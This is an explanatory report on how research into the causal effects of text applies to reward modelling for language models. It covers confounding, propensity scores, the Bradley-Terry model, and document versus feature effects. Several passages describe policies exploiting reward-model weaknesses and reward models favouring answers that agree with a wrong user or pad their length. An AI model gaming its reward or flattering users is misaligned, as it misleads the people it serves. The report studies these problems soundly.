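# What research on the causal effects of text teaches about reward modelling

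## Background on causal effects, texts and reward models

Researchers who study the causal effects of text want to know how a property of a text, such as its politeness or length, changes what readers do. Companies that build large language models make a closely related inference. They show people two answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model, a program whose scores predict those choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. Since about 2016, political scientists, statisticians and language researchers have worked out which assumptions such inferences require. Much, but not all, of what they found applies to reward models. These researchers take their vocabulary from the statistics of cause and effect.

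### Potential outcomes

Suppose a charity has written a fundraising email in two versions, one courteous and one blunt. Let Y be 1 if a reader donates and 0 if not. Each reader then has two potential outcomes: Y(1), what the reader would do on receiving the courteous version, and Y(0), what the same reader would do on receiving the blunt one. The effect on that reader is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees it, because a reader who has opened one version cannot go back and open the other one fresh. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give this difficulty its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference. The usual way round it is to estimate an average over many readers, the average treatment effect:

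ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over the population.

The obvious estimate is the donation rate among people who got the courteous email minus the rate among people who got the blunt one. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, call this the naive estimator. It goes wrong whenever there is a confounder, something that influences both which email people get and how they respond. Invented numbers show how wrong. The charity writes to 500 past donors and 500 new contacts, and its staff tend to save the courteous version for the past donors:

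| | Courteous: sent | Courteous: donated | Blunt: sent | Blunt: donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past donors | 400 | 140 (35%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| New contacts | 100 | 15 (15%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 155 (31%) | 500 | 70 (14%) |

Courtesy raises donations by 5 percentage points in both groups. The naive comparison shows a difference of 17 points because past donors donate more whichever email they read, and they also received most of the courteous emails.

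Getting back to the 5 points takes some assumptions. Write T for the version a reader received (1 for courteous, 0 for blunt) and C for the characteristics the analyst adjusts for, here only donor history. The first assumption is ignorability:

T ⊥ Y(0), Y(1) given C

In words: among readers with the same C, knowing which version someone received tells you nothing about how that person would respond to either. The analyst also needs overlap, meaning that readers of every kind had some chance of getting each version:

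0 < P(T = 1 | C = c) < 1 for every c

The probability in the middle of that line is the propensity score, e(c) = P(T = 1 | C = c), which is 0.8 for past donors and 0.2 for new contacts. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) proves that if ignorability holds given C, it also holds given e(C) alone, so one number can replace a long list of characteristics.

Assigning the treatment to each reader by coin toss would guarantee both ignorability and overlap. Without randomisation, we must judge whether ignorability holds, because the data cannot test it. A further assumption, consistency, can fail even with randomisation. It requires that the outcome we observe under a treatment is the potential outcome we defined for it, which fails if the treatment comes in unrecorded versions with different effects. Feder and colleagues use the example of a forum icon that is sometimes red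 and sometimes blue. This problem is much more common with texts, since there are many ways to write a courteous email.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Outcome regression is the most direct method. The analyst fits one model, μ₁(c), that predicts the response to the courteous version from a reader's characteristics, and another, μ₀(c), for the blunt version. Then the analyst predicts both responses for every reader and takes

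the average of μ₁(C) − μ₀(C)

which in the example is 35 − 30 for half the readers and 15 − 10 for the other half, so 5 points.

Inverse propensity weighting leaves the response unmodelled and reweights the readers instead:

the average of T·Y/e(C) − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − e(C))

A new contact had a 20% chance of getting the courteous email, so each one who got it counts five times, standing in for four who did not. The estimate for the courteous email is (140/0.8 + 15/0.2)/1000, or 25%. For the blunt email it is (30/0.2 + 40/0.8)/1000, or 20%, so the difference is again 5 percentage points.

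The augmented estimator, also known as the doubly robust estimator, starts from the predictions and then corrects them with the weighted prediction errors. For the courteous side it is

the average of μ₁(C) + T·(Y − μ₁(C))/e(C)

and the blunt side has the same form, with μ₀, 1 − T and 1 − e(C). In large samples it is right if either the propensity model or the outcome model is right. To see the correction at work, give it a poor outcome model that ignores donor history and predicts 31% for everybody who reads the courteous email. Past donors made 16 more donations than that model predicts (140 against 124) and new contacts made 16 fewer (15 against 31). Weighted, the errors are 16/0.8 − 16/0.2 = −60, or −6 points when spread over 1,000 readers. And 31 − 6 is 25, the correct figure.

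Both of these last estimators divide by the propensity score, so they become unstable when the score is small. If the staff had sent the courteous version to only 5 of the 500 new contacts, the score for new contacts would be 0.01 and each of those five people would count a hundred times. One extra donation among them would raise the estimated donation rate by 10 points, twice the effect the charity is trying to measure. The augmented estimator divides its prediction errors by the same 0.01, so its estimate would also change sharply. Outcome regression doesn't divide by the score, but it would have data from only those five people and would otherwise depend on the assumptions the analyst built into the model.

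Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, measured the effect of poor overlap in simulations with 500 people per dataset, about 40% of them treated, and a true effect of 1. With good overlap and correct models, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.10 for outcome regression, 0.19 for weighting and 0.11 for the augmented estimator. With poor overlap, the figures were 0.14, 1.04 and 0.47. When the augmented estimator also had a wrong outcome model, its error rose to 2.11, about double that of outcome regression with the same wrong model. The augmented estimator is attractive because it is meant to tolerate one wrong model, but that gave little protection here, under the conditions where an analyst would want it.

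Dropping people with scores below 0.05 or above 0.95 reduced that 2.11 to 0.19. With real people, leaving some out can also change the answer, because the effect can differ from person to person. The simulation doesn't show this drawback because every simulated person has the same effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives a real example of the instability, from a study of school meals and children's body mass index. The raw difference was 0.53, while outcome regression and the augmented estimator both put the effect near −0.02. Plain weighting gave −1.52, or −0.71 with the scores capped at 0.1 and 0.9.

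### Where the text comes in

A text can play several roles in a causal question, which Feder and colleagues illustrate with an online forum. If the forum's managers ask whether writing "you" makes a post more likely to draw a complaint, the text is the treatment. If they ask whether a week's suspension makes a user's later posts less toxic than a day's suspension would, the text is the outcome. If they ask whether a female profile icon attracts harassment, the text is a confounder, because a post's topic may be correlated with the author's icon and may also provoke harassment itself. Keith and colleagues review many studies that treat text as a confounder, including one of more than 63,000 students on Twitter that used their earlier posts to adjust an estimate of the effect of drinking on academic success.

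In reward modelling, text is the treatment, and the rest of this report focuses on that case. It involves a difficulty that is not apparent in the example of the charity's two emails. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) considers how biographies of political candidates affect the candidates' popularity. Every biography is unique, so knowing the effect of one is little help in predicting the effect of the next. Researchers can instead study a latent treatment, which is a property that many biographies share and that must be inferred from the words, such as whether the candidate is a lawyer. Egami and colleagues call the rule that turns a text into such a measure the codebook function, written g. It might be a team of students following written instructions, a search for the word "attorney", or a statistical model. They insist that there is no single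 correct g, and that some are better than others for a given question.

Assigning biographies at random removes confounders outside the text, such as which voters seek out which candidates. But in text-as-treatment studies, the confounders are often in the same document as the treatment. Lawyers' biographies tend to have other things in common, so an effect of those biographies doesn't establish an effect of being a lawyer. Feder and colleagues raise a similar worry about pronouns, since posts that say "you" may also differ in politeness, and they suggest that assigning texts to readers at random could avoid it. That works if the texts differ only in the pronoun. Randomly assigning existing posts leaves "you" as correlated with politeness as before.

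### From choices to a reward model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

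To learn from many such records, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, and y and y′ for the two responses (lower-case y is a text here, unlike the outcome Y above). Each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. When the scores differ by 1, the probability of picking the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. When they differ by 2, it is 88%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is a binary logit model of choice, which economists will recognise.

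The reward model itself is usually a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers train it by minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one. If the model scores the rejected response 1 point higher, the loss rises to 1.31, and training pushes the scores the other way. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses this loss, on preference data that it describes as noisy and often based on the judgments of language models instead of people.

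The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of text features, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If both responses share a feature to the same degree, it cancels, and the pair provides no information about that feature's weight.

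The fitted reward then trains the policy, the language model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

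The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces how the training recipe has grown. InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train its policy. Later recipes have many more stages, and for mathematics or code they often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, fit the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. These methods still rely on human choices, so they still face the problem of identifying what people were responding to.

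### Raters as readers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the most explicit account of how reward modelling corresponds to research on the causal effects of text. The rater is the reader, the prompt with its pair of responses is the treatment the rater happens to receive, and the rater's choice is the outcome.

| Study of a text's effects | Preference learning |
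|---|---|
| Reader | Rater |
| Text the reader receives | Prompt and pair of responses |
| Donation, vote or rating | Choice between the responses |
| Response to a text the reader never saw | Choice the rater would have made between two other responses |
| Propensity score | Probability that this prompt and pair come before this rater |

Each rater has a potential choice for every conceivable pair of texts, but we observe it only for the few pairs that the rater saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that, under consistency, ignorability and overlap, the observed share of raters who choose y over y′ equals the share who would choose it if every rater faced that pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this share determines the difference in reward between y and y′. The assumptions are hard to meet, because raters who write their own prompts partly choose their own treatment, and overlap cannot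 hold for literal texts when most pairs go to at most one rater.

The correspondence is also limited because a political scientist usually wants the effect of one feature, while a reward model predicts the response to whole texts. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, longer, more cautious and up to date, and predicting the rater's choice may not require identifying which of these qualities led to it. If the next thousand pairs resemble the last thousand, with the correct answers also the longer ones, a model that mostly scores length will predict the choices quite well.

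The effect of a single feature matters when somebody wants to do more than predict. A developer who reports that the model rewards caution is making a claim about the effect of caution, and one who tries to subtract an unwanted bonus for length is relying on a claim about the effect of length. These effects also matter when a policy is trained, because the policy can change which features occur together. For example, it can write long, careful-sounding answers that name the wrong president. The reward model's score for those answers depends on how much weight it gives each feature, which is hard to learn from training pairs that seldom varied the features separately.

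## The effect of a feature and the effect of texts that have it

Assigning texts to readers at random does not separate the texts' features from one another. *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two arguments for gun control by survey participants. One participant demanded gun control immediately and called guns "weapons of murder". Another called the subject controversial, admitted to being unsure how best to address it, and suggested that some basic legislation could be a start. The second argument is both humbler and less colourful. If readers rate the two differently, either quality could be the reason, and recruiting more readers will not settle which.

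### Splitting the document effect in two

Tierney and colleagues draw the situation as a causal diagram with two paths:

D → W → T → Y

D → W → Z → Y

D is the label on a document, such as "humble", and W is the document's words. T is the latent treatment, here humility itself. Z is everything else in the text that affects the reader, such as colourful language, and Y is the reader's response. An experimenter can randomise D by choosing at random whether to draw a text labelled "humble" or one without that label. Nobody can randomise T directly, because the only way to change a text's humility is to change its words, and that may change Z too. The diagram assumes that the labels are accurate, so that D = T, and that the same words convey the same T and Z to every reader.

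Write Y(t, z) for the response to a text with feature t and other content z. Let Z(1) be the other content of texts that have the feature, and Z(0) the other content of texts that lack it. The experiment with two piles estimates the document effect:

document effect = E[Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))]

Both the feature and the other content change here. To separate them, add and subtract Y(1, Z(0)), the response to a text that has the feature but otherwise resembles the texts without it:

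document effect = E[Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))] + E[Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(1, Z(0))]

The first term is the feature effect, since only T changes. The second is the part of the document effect that runs through Z.

Tierney and colleagues point out that different people need different effects. A social media company that ranks posts can use the document effect. If posts with a certain label attract more engagement, the company can promote them without knowing why. An author revising one message controls every word of it and usually wants the feature effect, because making the message humbler won't add the other things humble messages tend to contain.

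### A rater who ignores length

Suppose a rater ignores length and gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. If 80% of long answers are correct but only 40% of short ones, long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.4, so the document effect of length is 0.4. Lengthening all the short answers without changing whether they are correct leaves their average at 0.4. The feature effect of length is therefore 0, and the document effect comes entirely from the difference in correctness.

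The rater's choices between answers show the same pattern. Suppose the rater compares one long and one short answer, drawn independently, and tosses a coin when both are correct or both are wrong. Only the long answer is correct in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and only the short one in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The other 44% are ties, so the rater picks the long answer in 48 + 22 = 70% of pairs. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices with length as its only feature would give long answers a bonus of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, even though the rater doesn't care about length.

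A real reward model receives the whole answer as input, and if it could judge correctness perfectly, length would not improve its predictions. But suppose it judges correctness accurately only 80% of the time, for long and short answers alike. Among the answers it judges correct, 94% of the long ones really are correct, compared with 73% of the short ones. Length still helps to predict the rater's choice, so training will tend to give it some weight. The less reliably the model detects a quality the rater cares about, the more its predictions benefit from features that usually accompany that quality.

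### When randomising texts is enough

Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), set out when a randomised experiment does recover the effect of a feature. They make three assumptions that a careful experimenter can often defend:

- Each reader responds only to the text that he or she received, and texts reach readers at random.
- T and Z together capture everything in the text that affects the average response.
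- Every kind of other content occurs both with and without the feature.

They also require that T and Z be independent across the texts, that Z have no effect on the outcome, or both. If an unmeasured feature is correlated with T and also affects readers, the comparison will generally be biased, just as an omitted variable biases a regression.

Their example concerns negative campaign advertisements and turnout. The unmeasured feature is whether an ad is about policy, and the numbers are invented:

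| Type of ad | Share of all ads | Turnout among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, not about policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, about policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, not about policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, about policy | 10% | 39% |

Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in ads that are not about policy and by 11 points in ads that are. Half of the ads are about policy, so negativity lowers turnout by 8 points on average. In a randomised comparison, turnout is 36% for negative ads and 46.7% for the others, a difference of 10.7 points. This difference overstates the effect of negativity because turnout is higher for policy ads and few negative ads are about policy.

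Many published experiments are open to this problem. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019, that used texts as treatments. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, some other feature of the texts might explain the effect. One study of ethnic appeals compared a message encouraging people to vote with a control message about recycling, so the two differed in much more than the appeal. 97% of the survey experiments used only one text per condition, so their results might not hold for other texts with the same feature.

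In their own experiment, Fong and Grimmer tested whether information about American commitments to Hong Kong made people more willing to support the protesters there. From speeches in Congress they identified seven kinds of argument, including the US commitment under a 1992 law, the protesters' bravery, and the security threat from China. They wrote many versions of each, including 100 of the commitment argument, and combined them at random, which gave 555,660 possible texts. Each text had two or three arguments in total, whether or not the commitment was one of them. If the total had been fixed, adding the commitment would always have meant leaving out another argument.

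Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the United States should help the protesters. The commitment argument raised agreement by 5.2 points in December 2019 (standard error 1.7, 1,983 respondents) and by 2.7 points in an October 2020 replication (standard error 1.2, 2,072 respondents). The effects of the other six arguments were not distinguishable from zero in either round.

Texts with the commitment mentioned dates more often, and dates around 1990 could have made the obligation seem longstanding. Adjusting for dates reduced the estimated effects of the commitment only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5. Fong and Grimmer could code the dates after the experiment because the wording varied so much. With a single pair of texts, they would have had to run the experiment again.

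Language models write the responses in preference data whole, so the features of those responses aren't randomly assigned. Researchers have to adjust for other features instead, which works only for those that somebody has thought of and measured. Fong and Grimmer faced a similar limitation in a second study, of reactions to Donald Trump's tweets. They estimated that attacks on the media or Hillary Clinton lowered Democrats' ratings by 45 points on a scale from −200 to 200, or by 34 points after adjusting for positive sentiment.

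### What to hold fixed

Even with perfect data, researchers have to decide which feature effect they want. In the advertising example, the effect of negativity depends on whether an ad is about policy, so the average effect depends on the share of ads that are. Fong and Grimmer's figure of −8 averages over all ads. The feature effect in Tierney and colleagues' decomposition averages over texts without the feature, which here are the ads that aren't negative. Two thirds of those are about policy, which gives −9, and the remaining −1.7 of the document effect comes from policy content. Averaging over the negative ads, only a quarter of which are about policy, gives −6.5. So making the positive or neutral ads negative would lower turnout by 9 points, but toning down the negative ads would raise it by only 6.5.

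Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose another estimand, the controlled direct effect. They divide a text into a part that depends only on the feature, a part that depends only on other things the writer wants to convey, and a part that depends on both. In a polite email, these might be the word "please", the subject of the request, and an apology for the particular trouble it will cause. Let V stand for the subject and the apology together. Then

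CDE = the average, over texts with T = 1, of E[Y | V, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | V, do(T = 0)]

where "do" means that somebody sets the feature instead of merely observing it. The formula averages over texts that have the feature, as the −6.5 does. It also excludes any benefit of politeness that comes through the apology, because V stays the same on both sides. Gui and Veitch don't claim that this is the only reasonable definition. Its advantage is that researchers can estimate it from existing texts, provided that texts with the same V can be either polite or rude.

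Fong and Grimmer would count more of the text as part of the feature. They advise against adjusting for the tone of a negative ad, because the tone results from the ad being negative. The same question applies to length, since long answers usually explain more. A writer deciding whether to answer at length wants an effect that includes the value of the extra explanation, while a developer worried about padding wants one that excludes it. The claim that raters like long answers could refer to either effect.

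### What reward models respond to

Preference learning involves two outcomes, the rater's choice and the reward model's score, and a feature can affect one without affecting the other. In the length example, padding an answer doesn't change the rater's judgement, but it adds 0.85 to the length-only model's score. Length has a document effect on the rater's choices, and training on those choices gave it a feature effect on the model's score.

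Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for such effects. For each grade-school maths question, they obtained a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a much longer version of the correct one. These averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively. A reward model unaffected by length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the short version or the long one. All five models failed this test. An older model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the verbose answers, although it did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected.

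Arguably, 477 words is too many for a school maths problem, and a good reward model should mark such an answer down. Fein and colleagues accept that some sensitivity to length is reasonable, but they object that verbosity alone can make a model score a wrong answer above a correct one.

They also tested agreement with the user. They took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggested answer to the user's message. A model that scored only correctness would side with the user 100% of the time when the suggestion was right, and never when it was wrong. Fein and colleagues found:

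| Reward model | Sides with a user who is right | Sides with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |

These results don't show where the tendency came from. Raters may like agreement, in which case the models learned a real feature effect. Or agreeable answers may have been correct more often in the training data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) shows that the second explanation is possible by deliberately building such a correlation into the training data. The phrase "Yes, you are right." tended to accompany correct answers in training, but that link was weaker or absent in the test data. In the worst case, a standard reward model was right 47% of the time, no better than a random one.

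*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both effects for the same features. The researchers first examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the data behind four reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. These are document effects, since the responses also differed in other ways. The researchers then had a language model produce pairs that differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature.

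People's preference for structure was even stronger in these controlled pairs than in the training data, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time. People seem to like lists for their own sake. Their preference for jargon was weaker in the controlled pairs than in the training data, yet the reward models still favoured jargon and disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. We would expect this if jargon had accompanied something else that annotators valued, and the models had learned to reward the jargon. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that a feature may be more noticeable when it is the main difference between two responses, and the raters and questions differed between the two datasets.

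The concern about length is older than these studies. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024) investigated length in this kind of training, and later researchers cite it for finding that preference labels and learned rewards correlate with length. But that correlation between reward and length is a document effect, so it may overstate how much the reward model responds to length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *RATE* (2024) with a sentiment classifier, which has little reason to respond to length. They selected film reviews so that the long ones were increasingly positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then showed a growing "effect" of length on the classifier's output, but their causal estimate, from rewritten reviews, stayed near zero.

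When they applied both methods to leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length. They concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that this conclusion is too general. Their study compared longer and shorter versions of the same correct answer and found length effects in all five models. However, the effects ran in different directions, so a general bias towards longer answers would not explain them.

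Two results need similar caution. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models give lower average scores to longer maths answers. But the comparison covers answers to different questions, and reward scores are only comparable for the same prompt. Harder questions may need longer answers and also receive lower scores. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that combines scores on written criteria and was fitted to choices the language model Gemma made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight alone doesn't show whether Gemma favours flattery despite its instructions or the flattering answers had some merit that the criteria missed.

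### Whether the document effect is enough for ranking

A developer might reply that this doesn't matter if the reward model only has to rank responses like those it was trained on. In the length example, ranking by length gets 48 out of 56 pairs right, or 86%, when one answer is long, the other is short, and exactly one is correct.

An experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar supports the reply as far as it goes. They used responses with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a known formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on datasets in which the two qualities were more or less correlated, then tested them on new responses. Some tests kept the correlation from training and others made it negative:

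| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the middle column, even a correlation of 0.9 lowers the score by less than two points. The loss is larger in the last column, where guessing would score 50%. The model trained with no correlation also loses 4.8 points on the negatively correlated test, so the correlation in training explains only part of the loss. But the loss roughly doubles, to 9.8 points, at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset from which the responses were drawn.

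In a more practical test, Fein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question, before and after an intervention to remove the influence of length. Average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the influence of length did little harm for choosing among one model's answers.

The reply has a weakness even when the distribution stays the same, because the errors aren't spread evenly. In the length example, all 8 mistakes occur when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. For someone whose questions have short answers, accuracy would be much lower than the overall 86%.

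It is also hard to tell from ranking accuracy whether a reward model relies on the right features. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, for surface features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. In the benchmark's Focus section, length and formatting distinguished many of the rejected answers. In the section on precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate features was significant. Where such cues exist, a model can gain accuracy by using them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When a developer tries to remove one bias from a reward model, no score on a fixed set of responses can establish whether the attempt succeeded or would merely lead a policy to exploit another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response.

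Ranking existing responses is like a platform ranking posts, and the document effect is often good enough for that. Training a policy is more like an author revising a text, because training can change how features occur together.

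## Discovering which features of a text matter

Most of the reward-model studies described so far began with a suspected feature, such as length, agreement or jargon. Raters may also respond to features nobody has thought of. To find those, researchers have to search the texts, and often the raters' responses too, before they know which effect they want to estimate. This search can produce false findings even in a perfectly randomised experiment.

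### The supervised Indian buffet process

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, proposed a way to discover features and estimate their effects within one experiment. They wanted features that a text can have in any combination, so they decided against topic models, a common tool for summarising large collections of texts. A topic model describes each text by shares that add up to one. If the share of a biography about military service rises by 20 percentage points, the other shares must fall by the same total, and we can't tell which change readers reacted to.

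Their model is the supervised Indian buffet process. The name comes from an imagined buffet at which each diner takes any number of dishes. The diners stand for texts and the dishes for features. For each reader i, the model takes in a list of numbers, Xᵢ, that describes the words of the text, and the reader's response, Yᵢ. It assumes that the data arose as follows:

1. Text i either has feature k (zᵢₖ = 1) or lacks it (zᵢₖ = 0), and a share πₖ of all texts have it.
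2. Each feature has a word profile, Aₖ, which makes some words more common and others rarer. The words of a text reflect the sum of its features' profiles: Xᵢ = Σₖ zᵢₖAₖ + noise.
3. Each feature also has a weight, βₖ, and the response reflects the sum of the weights: Yᵢ = Σₖ zᵢₖβₖ + noise.

The researcher sees only X and Y, so the algorithm infers the rest. It starts with a guess about which texts have which features, and finds the word profiles and weights that fit this guess. It then uses those profiles and weights to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. It returns a word profile and a weight for each feature, and the probability that each text has each feature.

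Readers' responses influence the probabilities that the algorithm assigns to a text's features. Suppose a biography's wording leaves it unclear whether the candidate served in the army. If readers tend to like veterans, and this biography's reader gave it a high rating, the algorithm raises the probability of military service. This steers the search towards features that readers care about, but it would make an estimate of a feature's effect on those same responses circular. Fong and Grimmer therefore used the responses to discover features only in the training half of the data. In the test half, they inferred the features from the words alone and then regressed the responses on those features.

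They applied the method to 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of candidates for Congress, with names and other identifying details removed. A sample of 1,886 people rated up to four biographies each, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), which gave 2,651 ratings for training and 2,652 for testing. Fong and Grimmer ran the algorithm repeatedly with different settings, scored each result on how well its features' top words belonged together, and then used their own judgement to pick the version with the clearest features. It had ten, and they highlighted these five:

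| Feature | Some of its top words | Effect on rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | war, enlisted, army | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
| Military record | combat, rank, medal | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| Advanced degree | master arts, phd, policy | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| Political experience | elected, seat, committee | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| Legal training | law school, juris doctor, law firm | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

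If none of the ten features had any effect, we would expect only one interval to exclude zero for every two such experiments, so luck is unlikely to explain why five did. We can be less certain that the features themselves caused these effects, because Fong and Grimmer assume that readers would respond identically to any two biographies with the same ten features. That is a strong assumption, since lawyers' biographies have much else in common.

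### What makes a good codebook function

The fitted model is an example of what Egami and colleagues call a codebook function, g. In their paper, which *Science Advances* published in its final form in 2022, they list four properties that a good g should have:

- **Interpretability.** People can understand what it measures. One of the ten biography features has "bronze", "Germany", "Yale" and "football" among its top words, and an effect of that feature would be hard to explain to anyone.
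- **Theoretical interest.** It measures something that bears on the research question, ideally with a large effect.
- **Fidelity.** The label matches the texts, so that somebody who reads the label and then the texts is not surprised.
- **Tractability.** People or software can apply it reliably, with the time and data available.

Egami and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to give a specific measure a general label, which makes it sound more interesting but describes it less accurately. In the biographies, for example, labelling a "law degree" feature "education" would make it sound more important but could mislead, because legal training lowered ratings by about as much as other advanced degrees raised them.

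### Why reusing the data is dangerous

Researchers rarely know g in advance, so they read some of the documents, try a set of categories, and revise it. Egami and colleagues describe two problems with then estimating effects from the same documents.

An analyst who searches a sample for features that matter can overfit, which means mistaking chance patterns for real effects. Suppose raters choose between answers by tossing coins, so that no feature has any effect, and an analyst tests 100 features, each of which distinguishes the two answers in 400 pairs. For about 95 of the features, answers with the feature will win between 45.1% and 54.9% of their pairs, and about five features will fall outside that range by chance. The analyst might then report that raters prefer answers ending in a question because those answers won 56% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least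 one such false finding is over 99%.

The analyst can then retest those five features on 400 fresh pairs each. Each has a 5% chance of passing again, so on average 0.25 false findings survive, and there is a 77% chance that none do. The fresh pairs also give a less biased estimate of any real effect, because chance has usually inflated the effects of features that stand out in the first sample.

The analyst could instead apply a Bonferroni correction, testing each of the 100 features at the 0.05% level. This requires a count of the features, which an analyst doesn't have after reading through answers and choices and dropping unpromising ideas along the way. Egami and colleagues add that people find it easy to justify a pattern in text after seeing it, even when the pattern is random.

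The other danger is what they call an analyst-induced SUTVA violation. SUTVA, the stable unit treatment value assumption, requires among other things that each person's outcome depend only on that person's own treatment. Egami and colleagues illustrate the violation with an experiment on four people who write short answers, in which the text is the outcome:

| | Writes about, if treated | Writes about, if untreated |
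|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarisation | Immigration |

If the researcher treats persons 1 and 2, the answers cover two subjects, morals and immigration, and a sensible codebook has two categories. If the researcher treats persons 1 and 3 instead, the answers cover all four subjects and the codebook has four categories. Person 1 receives the same treatment and writes the same words both times, but person 1's measured outcome changes because the treatments of persons 2 and 3 changed. The researcher created this connection by building the codebook from the answers, even though the four people never influenced one another.

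The same thing happens when text is the treatment. In the training half of the biography experiment, whether an ambiguous biography counts as military depends partly on how other readers rated other biographies. Statisticians judge an estimator by what it would give, on average, if the experiment were rerun with new random assignments. That average is not clearly defined if each assignment leads to a different set of features.

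### Splitting the data, and what it costs

Egami and colleagues recommend the remedy that Fong and Grimmer used. The researcher randomly splits the documents into a training set and a test set, then develops g on the training set and may try as many versions as seem useful. The researcher then fixes g, its labels and the plan of analysis, and applies them to the test set once. No response in the test set can affect how g measures the texts there, which removes the SUTVA violation. Chance patterns from the training set are also unlikely to recur in the test set.

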